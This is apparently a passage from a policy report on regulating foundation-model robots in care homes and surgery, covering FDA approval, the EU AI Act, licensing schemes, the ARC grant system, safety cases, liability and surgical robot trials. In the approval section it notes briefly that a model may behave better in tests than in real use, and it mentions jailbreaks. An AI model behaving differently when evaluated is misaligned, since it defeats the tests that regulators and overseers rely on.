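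The institute acknowledges limits to the FDA's approach. The FDA looks mainly at risks to life from using a product, and pays less attention to wider harms such as discrimination. Trials can miss new kinds of risk. Over several generations of 510(k) comparisons, a device can also move far from the use that the FDA first approved. A multi-stage clinical trial can cost tens of millions of dollars, which favours large companies. The agency also relies on industry for expertise, sometimes with bad results. For example, the consultancy McKinsey advised it on opioid policy while companies were paying McKinsey to help them sell opioids. The institute adds that its sample was small and that many of its interviewees may strongly support FDA-style regulation. It did not try to establish whether another regulator would be a better model.

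### When approval works

Calls for an "FDA for AI" were common before the institute's paper and have continued since. The AI researcher Gary Marcus told a US Senate hearing in May 2023 that an FDA-like safety review should be the first priority, and 43 submissions to a federal consultation that year mentioned the FDA as an inspiration. *The 'Godfather of AI' Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process* (Shibu, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, one of the pioneers of modern AI, called for an approval system in October 2026.

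Carpenter and Ezell examine what a system they call approval regulation needs in order to work. In this system, a regulator makes a firm test its product and uses the results to decide whether the firm may proceed. The regulator's power to refuse also strengthens the testing, because a firm that needs permission tests more than it otherwise would and follows the regulator's methods more closely. The firm also has reason to behave well, because it will want permission for its next product.

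Approval before sale works only if the regulator can identify the product and the firms, measure the risks, check whether the tests took place, and notice when someone develops or sells a product without permission. All of this is easier with a manageable number of firms. Drugs fit these conditions well because a molecule doesn't change, and regulators know that many drugs can damage the liver, so they know to check for that harm and how to estimate its probability.

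Approval before sale suits the most advanced AI models much less well. Other companies can tune a model or surround it with new software, which changes its risks and makes it unclear when it has become a new product. Regulators may be unable to estimate the probability of some harms, or even to imagine them in advance. Red teaming doesn't fully solve this, because testers mostly try what they have already thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare it with the financial stress tests before 2008, which did not include a steep enough fall in house prices. A model may also behave better in tests than in use. Follow-up after approval is weak even for drugs. Five years after the FDA approved a group of drugs in 2008, companies had completed only 26 of the 85 further studies they had promised.

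Carpenter and Ezell stress that approval may still be possible for AI. The United States began regulating drugs in 1906 without a general power to block them before sale, and the present system took most of a century to develop.

Robots meet some of these conditions better than chatbots do. Scalds, falls and crushed fingers are familiar and can be counted, like liver damage but unlike the AI catastrophes Carpenter and Ezell have in mind. But a regulator can count these injuries only in finished robots. The product is also harder to define, because tuning for each use can make the model in the robot differ from the one the regulator approved.

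Others have also questioned whether the model is the right thing to approve. The AI Now Institute (2024), an American research group, thinks the FDA's approach transfers most directly to applications, where safety and effectiveness are easiest to check, and warns of "potentially intractable" problems at the level of the foundation model. It does like how premarket review puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer. *Certified Safe* (2024), which draws on Carpenter and Ezell, is more favourable and urges serious consideration of approval for the most advanced models, but it lists groundwork that regulators should pursue first.

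### The rules that exist now

The European Union regulates models directly but does not approve them. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required most providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy, publish a summary of their training content, and tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do. The last requirement would help a robot manufacturer most, and it is compulsory, unlike the confidential filings that the FDA has suggested. The Act presumes that a model has "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Providers of models with systemic risk must also reduce those risks, keep the models secure, report serious incidents, and test the models, including with adversarial tests.

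These duties only partly cover physical harm. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes effects on public health and safety, and a serious incident can be a single death or serious injury. But the voluntary code of practice that helps providers comply singles out four risks, which do not include injuries such as a scald in the bath: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The model that moves the robot may also fall outside the general-purpose rules, because the European Commission's guidelines identify general-purpose models mainly by their ability to generate language, images or video, and some control models produce only movements. Other parts of the AI Act and the machinery rules can apply to the finished robot, an overlap that Perlo and colleagues call confusing.

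China went further in June 2026, when Beijing's internet regulator approved two models built for humanoid robots, according to ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Humanoid Robot Center Secures Regulatory First with Dual Foundational AI Approvals* (2026). Both come from the state-backed Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center. Pelican-VL interprets scenes and plans tasks, and WoWu is a world model that predicts physical events such as collisions. The center plans to sell access to both, so the regulator has approved shared components before other companies build on them, much as *Safe before sale* recommends.

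The review included more than 100,000 simulated test cases, covering the origins of the data, the safety of the content and behaviour in unusual situations. The tests were set in homes, heavy industry and care facilities for older people, so they included physical behaviour, but it is hard to tell how much it counted. The legal basis is a set of 2023 interim measures for generative AI services, which regulators wrote mainly for services that offer text, images, audio and video to the public. That is hard to reconcile with ChinaTechNews's description of the rules as tailored to robots. Its report also gives no failure rates or pass mark. Simulated tests are also limited because models trained in simulation often behave differently in the real world.

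American laws on advanced models rely on disclosure. Laws passed in California, New York and Illinois centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In July 2026 the federal government was reportedly close to finishing a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models before release, but it was still unclear which models it would cover and how voluntary it would be (Hess, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, 2026). A petition has asked the FDA to say when a model is itself a medical device.

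### A model has no body

The main argument against relying on model review comes from Goemans and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, which develops models for robots. They argue that rules based on testing a model before release work less well as more of its abilities come from "non-model gains", meaning additions from outside the model. Three kinds already matter: more computing power while the model works on a task, tools and software built around it, and restricted assets such as classified data. Developers can't anticipate everything other people will do with these.

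They expect embodiment, connecting a model to sensors and motors, to become another such gain. A model with a body can act physically as well as provide information, so a factual error or a successful jailbreak can injure someone. They think managing this risk takes more than current model evaluations, and that model developers will need to work with hardware manufacturers.

Some of the missing information is very basic. Suppose a model tells an arm to swing towards the towel rail at half its maximum speed. The energy of the moving arm is roughly half its mass times the square of its speed:

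E = ½mv²

An instruction to move at half speed might move a small robot's 2-kilogram arm at 1 metre per second, which carries 1 joule, or a large robot's 20-kilogram arm at 2 metres per second, which carries 40 joules. Someone reviewing only the model cannot know which arm will receive the instruction. A reviewer who assumed the most dangerous plausible body would reject models that are safe in a light, slow robot that carries towels, while approval that assumed a light, slow one would mean little for a heavy humanoid. The same problem affects P1 and P2, because both depend on the robot, the room and the resident.

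Supporters of model review can reply that some of a model's traits are much the same whichever robot it controls. A reviewer can check whether the model resists jailbreaks, recognises bleach, keeps to its assigned tasks and identifies 50-degree water as dangerous for a frail person. Researchers have begun to build tests of this kind of judgement. *Safe before sale* divides the work similarly, with risks that cut across many uses handled at the model level and context-dependent risks handled by each sector's regulators. Goemans and colleagues would not object, because they want other kinds of oversight to complement model-level rules, not replace them.

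The reply is more convincing for the planning model than for the control model. A tester can put thousands of questions about baths to a planner without a robot, but whether a movement is safe depends on the particular arm and where it is. Tuning a model for a new robot can also change its behaviour, and Goemans and colleagues warn that a model that keeps learning after release could accidentally lose its safety training. The robot's manufacturer would therefore have to repeat at least some of the tests on the installed model.

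The best reason for reviewing the model separately is access to information. However thoroughly a manufacturer tests its robot, it may never learn about a flaw that the model's developer found in internal tests. The EU's approach shows that a law can require developers to share information about a model without giving a regulator a veto over its sale. A veto would put more pressure on a developer reluctant to share, but it would also delay products, and buyers might take approval of the model as proof that any robot running on it is safe.

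## The case for replacing product approval

Somebody decides before the sale that a product is safe enough, whether a regulator examines the finished robot or only its model. Critics think this decision comes too early and covers too little. A care home robot that passes its review in January may get a request in February that no reviewer thought of, and a new version of its model in March. Some critics would license robots based on their competence, as states license nurses. Others would authorise each robot separately for one task in one building, or require the manufacturer to maintain an argument that the robot is safe. Still others think voluntary standards and the courts are enough.

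### Licensing competence

Eglovitch reports that the FDA's discussion paper cites two recent studies for the claim that generative AI is "too broad, adaptive, and opaque" for current device rules. These are most likely two 2026 articles that Innolitics lists among the paper's sources, one by Patel and Blumenthal in *JAMA Health Forum* and the other by Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel in *JAMA*. Both articles argue for a policy without reporting an experiment.

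Patel of Google and Blumenthal of the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health want regulators to treat clinical AI "as a novel form of intelligence, not a traditional medical device", according to *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools* (Craven, 2026). They argue that no test before sale can capture how the tool will behave afterwards. They propose that the AI pass certification exams, practise under expert clinicians as a junior doctor does, and return for retraining and recertification. The FDA could run the system, or a new public-private board could certify and decertify the tools. Patel directs digital health strategy and regulatory affairs at Google, which develops models that such a board might certify, and so has a professional interest in what replaces the device rules.

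Bergman gives a more concrete version in an interview with Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health economics institute. He describes an AI that provides primary care in a rural clinic that has lost its doctors. It would first have to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three steps of the US Medical Licensing Examination. Human clinicians would then review its cases during a supervised period in the clinic. Its licence would cover a defined scope in that setting, such as taking histories and recommending next steps but not prescribing alone, and would expire after a year or two. Bergman thinks reviewing the model by itself is a mistake, because the clinical risk arises where somebody deploys it.

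*Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and colleagues, 2025) had already proposed a similar scheme. The developer would obtain a core licence for the base model, which would then go through an "AI residency" in an accredited clinic (Medical Dialogues, *From software to practitioner*). The appeal of all these schemes is that oversight continues after the first decision, as it does for medical trainees, who are "not approved once and left alone" (Canadian Healthcare Technology, 2026).

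Licensing can also reduce regulation. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill for American states, would create a board to license clinical AI, but the board would need a two-thirds majority to pass any rule that restricts what the AI may do or limits entry to the market. Device law requires the manufacturer to show that its product is safe enough to sell, whereas this bill would give the harder task to those who want a restriction.

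The FDA's own version stays within device regulation. It has two stages. In the first, benchmarking, the manufacturer puts the finished device through reusable tests outside the clinic. Innolitics lists ten elements:

- Three concern safety: recognising an emergency and calling for help, staying within scope, and admitting uncertainty.
- Four concern clinical proficiency: knowledge, gathering information, calculation and communication.
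- Two concern whether performance holds up across repeated runs, rephrased questions and different groups of people.
- One applies only to systems that plan and carry out several steps. It covers planning within safe limits, noticing when a tool has failed, and stopping for a human before an irreversible action.

The last element fits the bath best, because nobody can undo helping a resident into scalding water. The manufacturer would choose the elements that suit the device's use and risk, and set the pass marks beforehand. The judges must be independent of both the manufacturer and the model's developer, which would also apply to a language model acting as a judge.

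The FDA calls the second stage clinical confirmation. It could take five forms, which expose patients to progressively more risk:

1. **Retrospective evaluation** runs the device on records of real patients. The care home could use past requests for baths.
2. **Shadow deployment** runs the device alongside normal care but hides its outputs from the staff. The robot's model would choose a temperature while a carer ran the bath.
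3. **Standardised patient interactions** use trained actors. One might mumble a request for a "toasty" bath.
4. **Clinician adjudication** has clinicians judge how the device handled real cases.
5. **A prospective study** follows patients from the start, sometimes as a randomised trial.

Not every device would need a prospective study. A device could pass by doing as well as a panel of qualified clinicians, or as well as "a median clinician in practice", according to Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026). The FDA also asks whether the comparison should sometimes be with the care a patient would get without the device, according to the law firm WSGR. That comparison could favour even a fairly clumsy robot if a resident would otherwise wait three days for a bath.

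Retrospective evaluation and shadow deployment would work much less well for robots than for software that gives advice. The robot never moves in either test, so the manufacturer could check which temperature the model chooses but not how the robot moves. The manufacturer would have to test the physical part of the job with actors, mannequins and closely supervised residents.

Lenz points out that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially verification and validation, which device makers already do. If so, the FDA is adopting the terms of licensing more than its legal structure.

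### What an exam shows about a machine

Exams work for people partly because examiners can assume abilities they don't test. A candidate who passes a nursing exam also knows that kettles are hot and will stop if the patient screams, although no question covered either point. The median human score is a sensible pass mark for a machine only if a machine that reaches it also has these untested abilities.

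Supporters and critics of licensing disagree about how closely a model's errors resemble a person's. *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence* (Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye, 2025), an editorial on Bressman's proposal, suggests that models may make mistakes analogous to ours, through gaps in knowledge or lapses in judgement. McCoy, a critic of licensing whose views appear in an article reposted by Awesome Capital (2026), objects that AI thinks nothing like a person and needs tests of its own. *The arc of uncertainty across clinicians' interactions with AI* describes two differences between models and people: a model may give different answers to the same input, and it tends to state them all confidently, however uncertain it is. A nurse who is unsure about the water will often hesitate, which a colleague can see.

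Evidence from robotics supports McCoy. In 2025 Google DeepMind researchers published ASIMOV-2.0, a set of tests of whether frontier models understand physical danger. Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC*, summarise the results. The models did better with written descriptions than with video or action. When a task combined a particular robot's limits, the physics and the images, no model kept its rate of rule violations below 30%. Newer models have surpassed those tested, so the 30% figure is out of date. But a model that can explain in writing why 50-degree water is dangerous may still fail to act on that knowledge, and a written exam would not reveal this.

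A failed exam is therefore more informative than a pass. The FDA's plan to repeat and rephrase questions helps, because it tests for a kind of inconsistency that examiners rarely need to check for in people. The supervised period provides even better evidence, because the robot has to do the job.

Rittenberg and colleagues, who are sympathetic to licensing, do not settle who would take responsibility for the AI's decisions and liability for its errors, or whether boards with the right expertise can exist. They also expect that some central regulation will still be needed before deployment. Suspension would also be more disruptive for a model than for a nurse, because suspending the model in the care home would stop 1,000 robots on the same day. The operator would have a strong argument for delaying the suspension, which weakens the threat that makes licences work.

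### One robot, one task, one site

Eide and Holt would grant permission in much smaller units than a whole product. Their September 2026 proposal, ARC (Autonomous Robotics Compliance), is based on the distinction between what a robot can do and what it is allowed to do. For example, a robot that can carry insulin to a resident does not automatically have permission to administer it.

ARC has three layers. The model is first tested on ASIMOV-Agentic, a DeepMind safety test. An independent body then scores the whole robot on eight abilities, including whether it recognises when it should not act. Finally, the site's operator and a named responsible person issue a "grant", which covers one identified robot, one class of task and one site. One robot can hold several grants with different levels of autonomy, from A0 (a person controls it remotely) to A5 (no supervision or limits). No grant can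 currently be given at A5, because Eide and Holt think the evidence could not support it.

Three further classifications limit the autonomy of a grant:

| What ARC classifies | Classes | Effect on the grant |
|---|---|---|
| Human contact | C0 none; C1 nearby or in conversation; C2 physical help; C3 clinical action on the body | C2 stops at A2 (supervised), with live supervision; C3 stops at A1 (assisted) |
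| Environment | E0 controlled industrial site; E1 certified institution; E2 private household | Experience in one class does not count towards a higher one |
| Learning | LM0 frozen; LM1 updates released after checks; LM2 learning on site; LM3 learning across a fleet | LM0 and LM1 stop at A4, LM2 at A3, and LM3 at A2 unless each site controls the changes |

A new grant is provisional. In Eide and Holt's example, a robot that delivers meals in a care home starts at A2. To earn A3, "conditional autonomy", it needs at least 400 supervised hours on that task at that site, with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours. This allows one intervention in 400 hours, or 50 days of work at 8 hours a day. When something goes wrong, the robot must also secure what it is holding, announce the problem, move to a safe position, notify the responsible person and wait, in that order. It must do this properly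 at least 98% of the time, and no serious incident may remain unresolved.

Permission can also shrink automatically. If a robot stops meeting the conditions, its grant is suspended and it drops one level of autonomy. A minor injury or near miss also triggers suspension. An injury that needs treatment, or any harm to a vulnerable person, triggers revocation and a mandatory report. Almost everyone in a care home is vulnerable, so a robot there could lose its grant over a single bruise. This strictness is admirable, but it gives staff a reason not to report bruises.

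A larger problem is that the contact classes are based on how closely a robot touches people, which is a poor guide to how badly it can hurt them. Helping a resident into the bath is C2, so a robot could never do it without live supervision. Filling the bath in an empty bathroom is C0, the least restricted class, even though water that is too hot could kill the next person to step in. A manufacturer would still need a hazard analysis to identify that risk.

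The main objection to permission by site is the amount of supervision it requires. If each of the 1,000 robots had to earn its own grant, the operator would need 400,000 supervised robot-hours for a single class of task. With one supervisor per robot, that is about 230 years of full-time work. Pooling the hours of identical robots would require far less supervision, but the grants would then no longer depend on each robot's own record. Hospitals already face a milder version of this burden with ordinary medical AI. OR Manager's *Considerations for responsible AI use and regulation* (2025) reports legal scholars' warning that without a unified system for evaluating products, the work falls on individual hospitals, and smaller ones struggle most.

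Some of the burden is worth accepting because a robot that does well in one care home could do badly in another where, for example, the taps turn the other way. Bergman calls local validation non-negotiable and cites the Epic Sepsis Model, a hospital prediction tool, to show that a vendor's good results may not hold for another hospital's patients.

ARC is at an early stage. Eide and Holt call the thresholds "informed governance proposals" and acknowledge that nobody has validated them empirically. They hope a Nordic research programme on robots in residential care, which runs until 2029, will supply the data. The method for building and scoring the ability tests is also unfinished. Their sample robot scores 720 for generalisation against a minimum of 750, but nobody can say what those 30 points mean until the method is finished. In addition, 400 hours is far too short to reveal a rare fatal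 accident. Eide and Holt also have an interest in seeing regulators adopt the certification scheme and the rules for grants, because they belong to Wybe Labs, the company that wrote both.

### A safety case in place of a hazard file

An ISO 14971 file starts with hazards and works towards controls, whereas a safety case starts with the claim that the system is safe and breaks it into smaller claims until each one is supported by evidence. Supporters of safety cases think they suit autonomous machines better because developers have to explain why their tests and controls are sufficient, which a completed list of hazards doesn't do.

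UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles and similar products first published in 2020, takes this approach. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, led the drafting. The standard lets developers choose their own design, methods and number of test miles, but their safety argument must cover a long list of topics, with prompts about hazards that engineers tend to forget. An independent assessor must review the argument. After release, developers track safety performance indicators, which are measurements that can show that a claim in the argument is false.

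For the care home, the main claim might be that the robot will not scald anyone when it runs a bath. A supporting claim could be that water from the bath taps never exceeds 41 degrees, with tests of the mixing valve as evidence. A thermometer in the bath could serve as the indicator, and a single reading of 45 degrees would show that something in the argument was wrong. A good assessor would also ask whether the robot can carry boiling water from the kitchen kettle to warm a cooling bath. If it can, the main claim may be false even if the claim about the taps is true.

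Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, criticizes conventional risk analysis on different grounds. She argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that many accidents happen when no component has failed. A standard example is the Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999. Investigators concluded that its software probably mistook a jolt from the unfolding legs for touchdown and shut off the engines while the craft was still in the air. The sensors and software had worked as specified. In the care home, the robot might leave the final temperature check to the nurse while the nurse leaves it to the robot. A list of component failures would miss this because neither has malfunctioned.

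Leveson therefore treats safety as a matter of control, and asks who or what must keep the water below a safe temperature and what they need to know to do it. STPA, a method for finding hazards, grew out of this work. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) places STPA in a tradition that concentrates on hardware and basic software, below the level at which a foundation model makes decisions. That description seems too narrow, because Leveson's analysis also covers operators, managers and regulators, and can treat a model as one more controller with an imperfect picture of the world.

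She is also a prominent critic of safety cases. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, whereas a hazard analyst looks for ways it could be unsafe. The official review of the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006, which killed 14 people, supports her concern. It found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and that the people preparing it had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway. UL 4600's independent assessors and indicators are meant to counter this bias, but assessors can only challenge an argument about a system they understand, and few people understand foundation models well.

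Medical device regulation already makes some use of safety cases. From 2005 to 2009, the FDA received about 56,000 reports of adverse events involving infusion pumps, and manufacturers carried out 87 recalls. The causes included software defects and confusing controls. The agency responded with draft guidance in 2010, and its final guidance of 2014 recommends that pump makers include a safety case in their 510(k) notifications. Manufacturers still identify hazards and control risks as usual, then use the results as evidence in the safety case. This precedent therefore supports adding a safety case to the hazard file more than it supports replacing the file. An infusion pump also has one narrow purpose, and nobody has shown that a manufacturer could write an equally convincing safety case for a robot that accepts any request.

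### Relying on standards and the courts

The most radical alternative is to let companies sell robots without prior permission and make the companies pay if a robot hurts someone. Adam Thierer, an American technology policy analyst, defends this general approach in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He would allow experiments with new technology by default and deal with problems as they appear, through voluntary standards, existing law and lawsuits. He argues that regulators who try to prevent every imaginable harm also prevent benefits that nobody can measure, because the products never exist. He accepts precaution where a harm is highly probable, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. A single scald is irreversible, but he probably would not consider it catastrophic.

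Many people in health care hold milder versions of the view. McCoy expects some of the safeguards for medical AI to come from tort law, the law of compensation for injuries. The American Enterprise Institute argues in *New FDA policies could limit the full value of AI in medicine* that tools that only inform clinicians should not need premarket review. That exemption would not cover a robot that acts on residents directly. In voluntary guidance, the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI recommend regular bias audits and training for each staff role, according to *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026).

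One advantage of liability over approval is that a patient injured by an unapproved product can have more legal remedies than one injured by an approved device. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that premarket approval blocks many injury claims under state law.

The reply is that liability works badly when several companies share control of a machine. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) is mainly about jobs and market power, but the point applies to accidents too. The model or platform provider shapes what the robot can do, while the harm happens where someone uses it. If a robot scalded a care home resident, the family would probably sue the home, which would blame the robot's manufacturer, which would blame the model's developer. Liu also notes that the main American voluntary framework for AI risk does not require disclosure and has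 no enforcement. Without disclosure, the family may never see the test results it needs to prove its case.

Legislators can fix part of this problem. European product liability rules that apply from 9 December 2026 treat software as a product, extend liability to makers of defective components, and let courts presume a defect when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove one. The rules do less about the amount of compensation. Courts often base compensation for a death largely on lost earnings, and a ninety-year-old has almost none. The threat of a lawsuit therefore gives the least protection to very old people, who are the most likely to die from a hot bath.

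## Surgical robots, where device rules already apply

A surgical robot is clearly a medical device. Its maker needs the FDA's permission to sell it in the United States, usually through a 510(k) notification, and has to manage its risks much as a pump maker does. Researchers have also begun to run surgical robots on vision-language-action models, so surgery is one field where device rules already bear on robot foundation models. An operation on one organ by a trained team is about as limited as a robot's use can get, so surgery should be a good test of whether limiting the use makes the device process workable.

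### Who decides and who moves

Engineers often rate surgical robots on a scale of autonomy. The table gives one version, and its last column comes from a systematic review of the surgical robots that the FDA cleared from 2015 to 2023.

| Level | Who decides and who acts | Share of cleared robots |
|---|---|---|
| 1, robot assistance | The surgeon controls the movements, and the robot may steady them or scale them down | 86% |
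| 2, task autonomy | The surgeon specifies a task, such as a row of stitches, and the robot carries it out | 8% |
| 3, conditional autonomy | The robot proposes a plan and carries it out once the surgeon approves | 6% |
| 4, high autonomy | The robot decides and acts while a surgeon supervises | None |
| 5, full autonomy | The robot performs the operation without a surgeon | None |

The reviewers searched FDA databases in December 2023, screened 37,981 records and found 49 robots that met their definition. They rated each robot by the decisions it could make and the actions it could take. The FDA recognised only two of the 49 as using machine learning, although more were advertised as using it.

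The FDA has cleared dozens of surgical robots, but only a handful make any decisions, so surgery is a weaker precedent than it first appears. If a surgeon steers a Level 1 robot into the wrong duct, the error of judgement is the surgeon's. The manufacturer has to deal with broken instruments, delays and stray movements, but it can leave the decision about where to cut to someone with years of training. With a vision-language-action model, the device makes part of that decision.

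A single level also hides which parts of the job the robot has taken over. IEC/TR 60601-4-1, a technical report on medical electrical equipment with some autonomy, divides the job into four functions: generate, execute, monitor and select. Wang, Bai and Ren (2026), in *How can reasoning capability empower the AI copilot robot in endoscopic surgery*, apply them to a proposed assistant for operations through small incisions or natural openings:

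- **Generate:** the model works out possible movements from the surgeon's instruction and the video.
- **Select:** the surgeon chooses the task. The model may choose only between small movements, within limits approved in advance.
- **Execute:** the robot makes the movement, and the surgeon can override it at any time.
- **Monitor:** the model keeps track of the tissue, the instruments and its own uncertainty.

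This puts the assistant at about Levels 2 and 3, and Wang and colleagues say they are not aiming for 4 or 5. ISO/TS 24971-2 also has an autonomy scale, but the four functions are more useful for hazard analysis than a level, because each can fail separately and a person can take back one without taking back the others. A care home robot that runs a bath on its own performs all four, so nobody else is monitoring the temperature if it selects 50 degrees.

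### Excised organs, silicone and pork belly

At Johns Hopkins University, a robot running a system called SRT-H has done part of a gallbladder removal by itself. SRT-H pairs a control model with a planner that writes instructions and corrections in ordinary language. The researchers trained it on 17 hours of video of gallbladder removals in animal cadavers, according to heise online's *Surgical robot performs gallbladder surgery independently*. The test covered the 17 tasks of the clipping and cutting stage, including identifying ducts and arteries, placing clips and cutting with scissors. Cosmos' *Watch robot perform gallbladder surgery in pig* reports that people can also correct the robot aloud, for example by telling it to move its left arm a bit.

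The robot succeeded on all eight gallbladders without human intervention. GDN Online reports that the researchers had already removed the organs from pigs, so the robot didn't have to deal with bleeding or breathing. The organs' anatomy varied considerably, which makes the result more impressive, but the robot took longer than a surgeon would. Eight operations is also a small sample, since a robot that failed 3 in 10 would still succeed eight times in a row about 6% of the time.

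SRT-H learned one procedure, but Nelson, Chen and colleagues (2026) wanted a model that could learn many. For *Open-H-Embodiment*, they collected 780 hours of video matched with robot movements, from 49 institutions and 20 types of robot. About 64% of the hours came from operations on human patients. They used the surgical part of the data, about 600 hours, to adapt a general robot model from NVIDIA, and called the result GR00T-H.

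In the main test, GR00T-H had to place a stitch in a silicone pad that stood in for tissue. In all 20 attempts it picked up the needle and passed it from one instrument to the other. It pushed the needle through the pad in 12 and finished the knot in 5. Three other models, including the one GR00T-H was built on, finished none.

The next test used pork belly with the skin on. Nelson and colleagues divided a suture into 29 steps and tested each step separately, ten times. The average success rate was 64% for individual steps, not whole sutures. GR00T-H tied knots perfectly but was poor at cutting the thread, succeeding 2 and 3 times out of 10 on the two cutting steps. If the steps were independent and the robot could not retry, it would complete ten of the harder steps in a row less than once in 4,000 attempts.

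GR00T-H also cannot detect torn tissue, a broken instrument or a patient who moves, all of which any hazard analysis would list early. Nelson and colleagues want the model tested in animals before anyone considers using it in people. NVIDIA's *GR00T-H* documentation restricts it to research and development, which in device terms is an intended use that excludes patients.

Device makers do much of their testing on phantoms, so a second experiment with GR00T-H is worrying. In *SurgVIL*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained GR00T-H on 700 demonstrations of cutting a clipped duct or artery on a gallbladder phantom. The table shows how often it made the right cut without damaging other tissue, with and without surgical video added to the training.

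| Test subject | Trained on phantoms only | With surgical video added |
|---|---|---|
| Phantom | 16 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Excised tissue, normal layout | 4 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| Excised tissue, unusual layout | 5 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

A manufacturer that tested only on phantoms would have measured 80% and delivered 20%. Adding more phantom demonstrations does not seem to close this gap. In a separate needle task, doubling their number did not improve GR00T-H's results on animal tissue. The models trained only on phantoms often misjudged depth or approached the wrong tube. The care home robot's manufacturer should expect a similar gap between mannequins and residents.

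Knee surgery allows tighter limits, because bone keeps its shape and a surgeon can plan the cuts from scans. *ArthroCut* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on recordings of 21 patients' knee replacements. The model outputs actions in a small fixed vocabulary, and other software blocks impossible commands, such as an order to cut before the saw is aligned. This constrained design is close to that of Aidoc's scan software, except that the output moves a saw. On an artificial knee on a bench, the model succeeded 86% of the time over seven trials. Commercial knee robots are more limited still, and mostly follow cuts planned beforehand under a surgeon's continuous supervision.

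Some surgical robots have been tested on live animals. Nelson and colleagues cite a learned system that held back tissue and packed gauze inside a living body. Humanoid robots also operated on two live pigs in July, according to ABC News' *Humanoid robots make history, perform 2 surgeries in pigs for 1st time* (2026). Surgeons controlled the humanoids remotely, according to Curl's *Humanoid Robots Perform World-First Surgeries Without Doctors Present in Medical Breakthrough* (2026), which puts the robots at Level 1 on the autonomy scale.

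None of these experiments let a foundation model operate on a patient. Surgeons still control operations in hospitals, according to *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room* (Nordqvist, 2026).

### What an operation supplies

The results are poor by clinical standards, but anyone can see roughly how far they fall short. That is harder to judge for a robot in a home. Surgery makes this judgment possible by providing five things that medical device risk management needs.

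A surgical robot performs a named procedure. Removing a gallbladder, for example, has known steps and known injuries, so analysts can assess the hazards of each step and testers can say whether the robot succeeded. Running a bath is also a named task, but a request like "Help Mrs Jones with whatever she needs" has no set steps to analyze and no clear test of success.

Surgeons also have their patient's scans, medical history and list of allergies, and ArthroCut takes the patient's own scans as an input. A care home has fairly good information too, since it keeps records of who is frail and who cannot feel heat. A private household may have no such records.

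The operating room is also controlled, which keeps obstacles such as walking frames out of the robot's way. Schmidgall, Kim and colleagues (2024) argue in *General-purpose foundation models for increased autonomy in robot-assisted surgery* that surgical robots suit large models unusually well because they stay in one place, where they do not run on batteries and can use large computers nearby.

A trained supervisor is present throughout surgery and can stop the robot and finish the operation by hand. In the care home, by contrast, the person nearest the robot may be the resident in the bath.

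Lastly, surgical robots can be compared with human surgeons, who injure the main bile duct in about 4 of every 1,000 keyhole gallbladder removals, often because they mistake one tube for another, much as the phantom-trained models did. A manufacturer can use that rate as an acceptance criterion, though showing with 95% confidence that a robot does no worse would take about 750 operations without such an injury. A similar criterion would be harder to set for a robot that runs baths in a care home, because few care homes are likely to know how often their staff run them too hot.

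Even all five limits together don't rule out unforeseen events or untested uses. Schmidgall and colleagues concede that nobody can generally prepare for every event before an operation, and that surgeons have to adapt to things they have never seen. Surgeons also use robots in ways that manufacturers haven't shown to be safe. In 2019 the FDA warned that nobody had established the safety of robotic mastectomies, which some surgeons were already performing. The first robotic operation, a brain biopsy in 1985, used a standard factory arm. Westinghouse, which marketed the arm, stopped the surgeon from continuing to use it because of safety concerns. A company that sells a general-purpose robot to thousands of customers would find it harder to intervene.

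### The path to approval

In December 2025, clinicians, engineers, companies and federal agencies met in Indianapolis to discuss medical robots. The final report, *Workshop on Robotics & AI in Medicine* (Wachs, 2026), concludes that autonomy in medicine will be incremental, layered and human-centred. It names trust, standards and regulatory alignment as critical gaps. Participants also said that a lack of data, standard evaluation methods and clear regulatory pathways hinders deployment. The organisers held the workshop partly to make the case for a new research centre, which Wachs directs, so the strong demand they found for one is unsurprising. The diagnosis is still believable, because the experiments with GR00T-H and SRT-H used different tissue, tasks and definitions of success, so a regulator could not easily compare them.

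Incremental autonomy fits the limited-use view well. A manufacturer could apply first for a robot that holds tissue where the surgeon points, then for one that ties knots, and leave cutting until the evidence is much better. Each application would have its own hazards, tests and comparator, but this approach would be slower. In its abstract, the Hamlyn Symposium panel *The role and risks of AI in the future of surgical robotics*, which included people from NVIDIA and the robot maker CMR Surgical, asks whether clinical use of an autonomous vision-language-action model is realistic even in the 2030s. Progress since 2024 suggests that the models could be ready sooner than the rules. In a 2025 white paper, the American surgical society SAGES calls for principles that would make digital surgery safe and speed its delivery to patients.

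### When the surgeon only watches

All of this depends on the supervisor, and supervision may get weaker as robots get better. At Level 1 the robot stops when the surgeon stops, so the surgeon has to keep paying attention. At Level 3 the surgeon approves a plan and then watches. If the robot is right 99 times out of 100, the surgeon has to stay alert through 99 uneventful operations to catch the bad one, and may have only a moment to stop the robot before it cuts.

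Human supervision works under good conditions. Chen and colleagues stopped trials by hand when the robot seemed likely to damage tissue. But they expected failures, and each trial lasted at most 40 seconds, while an operation can last hours.

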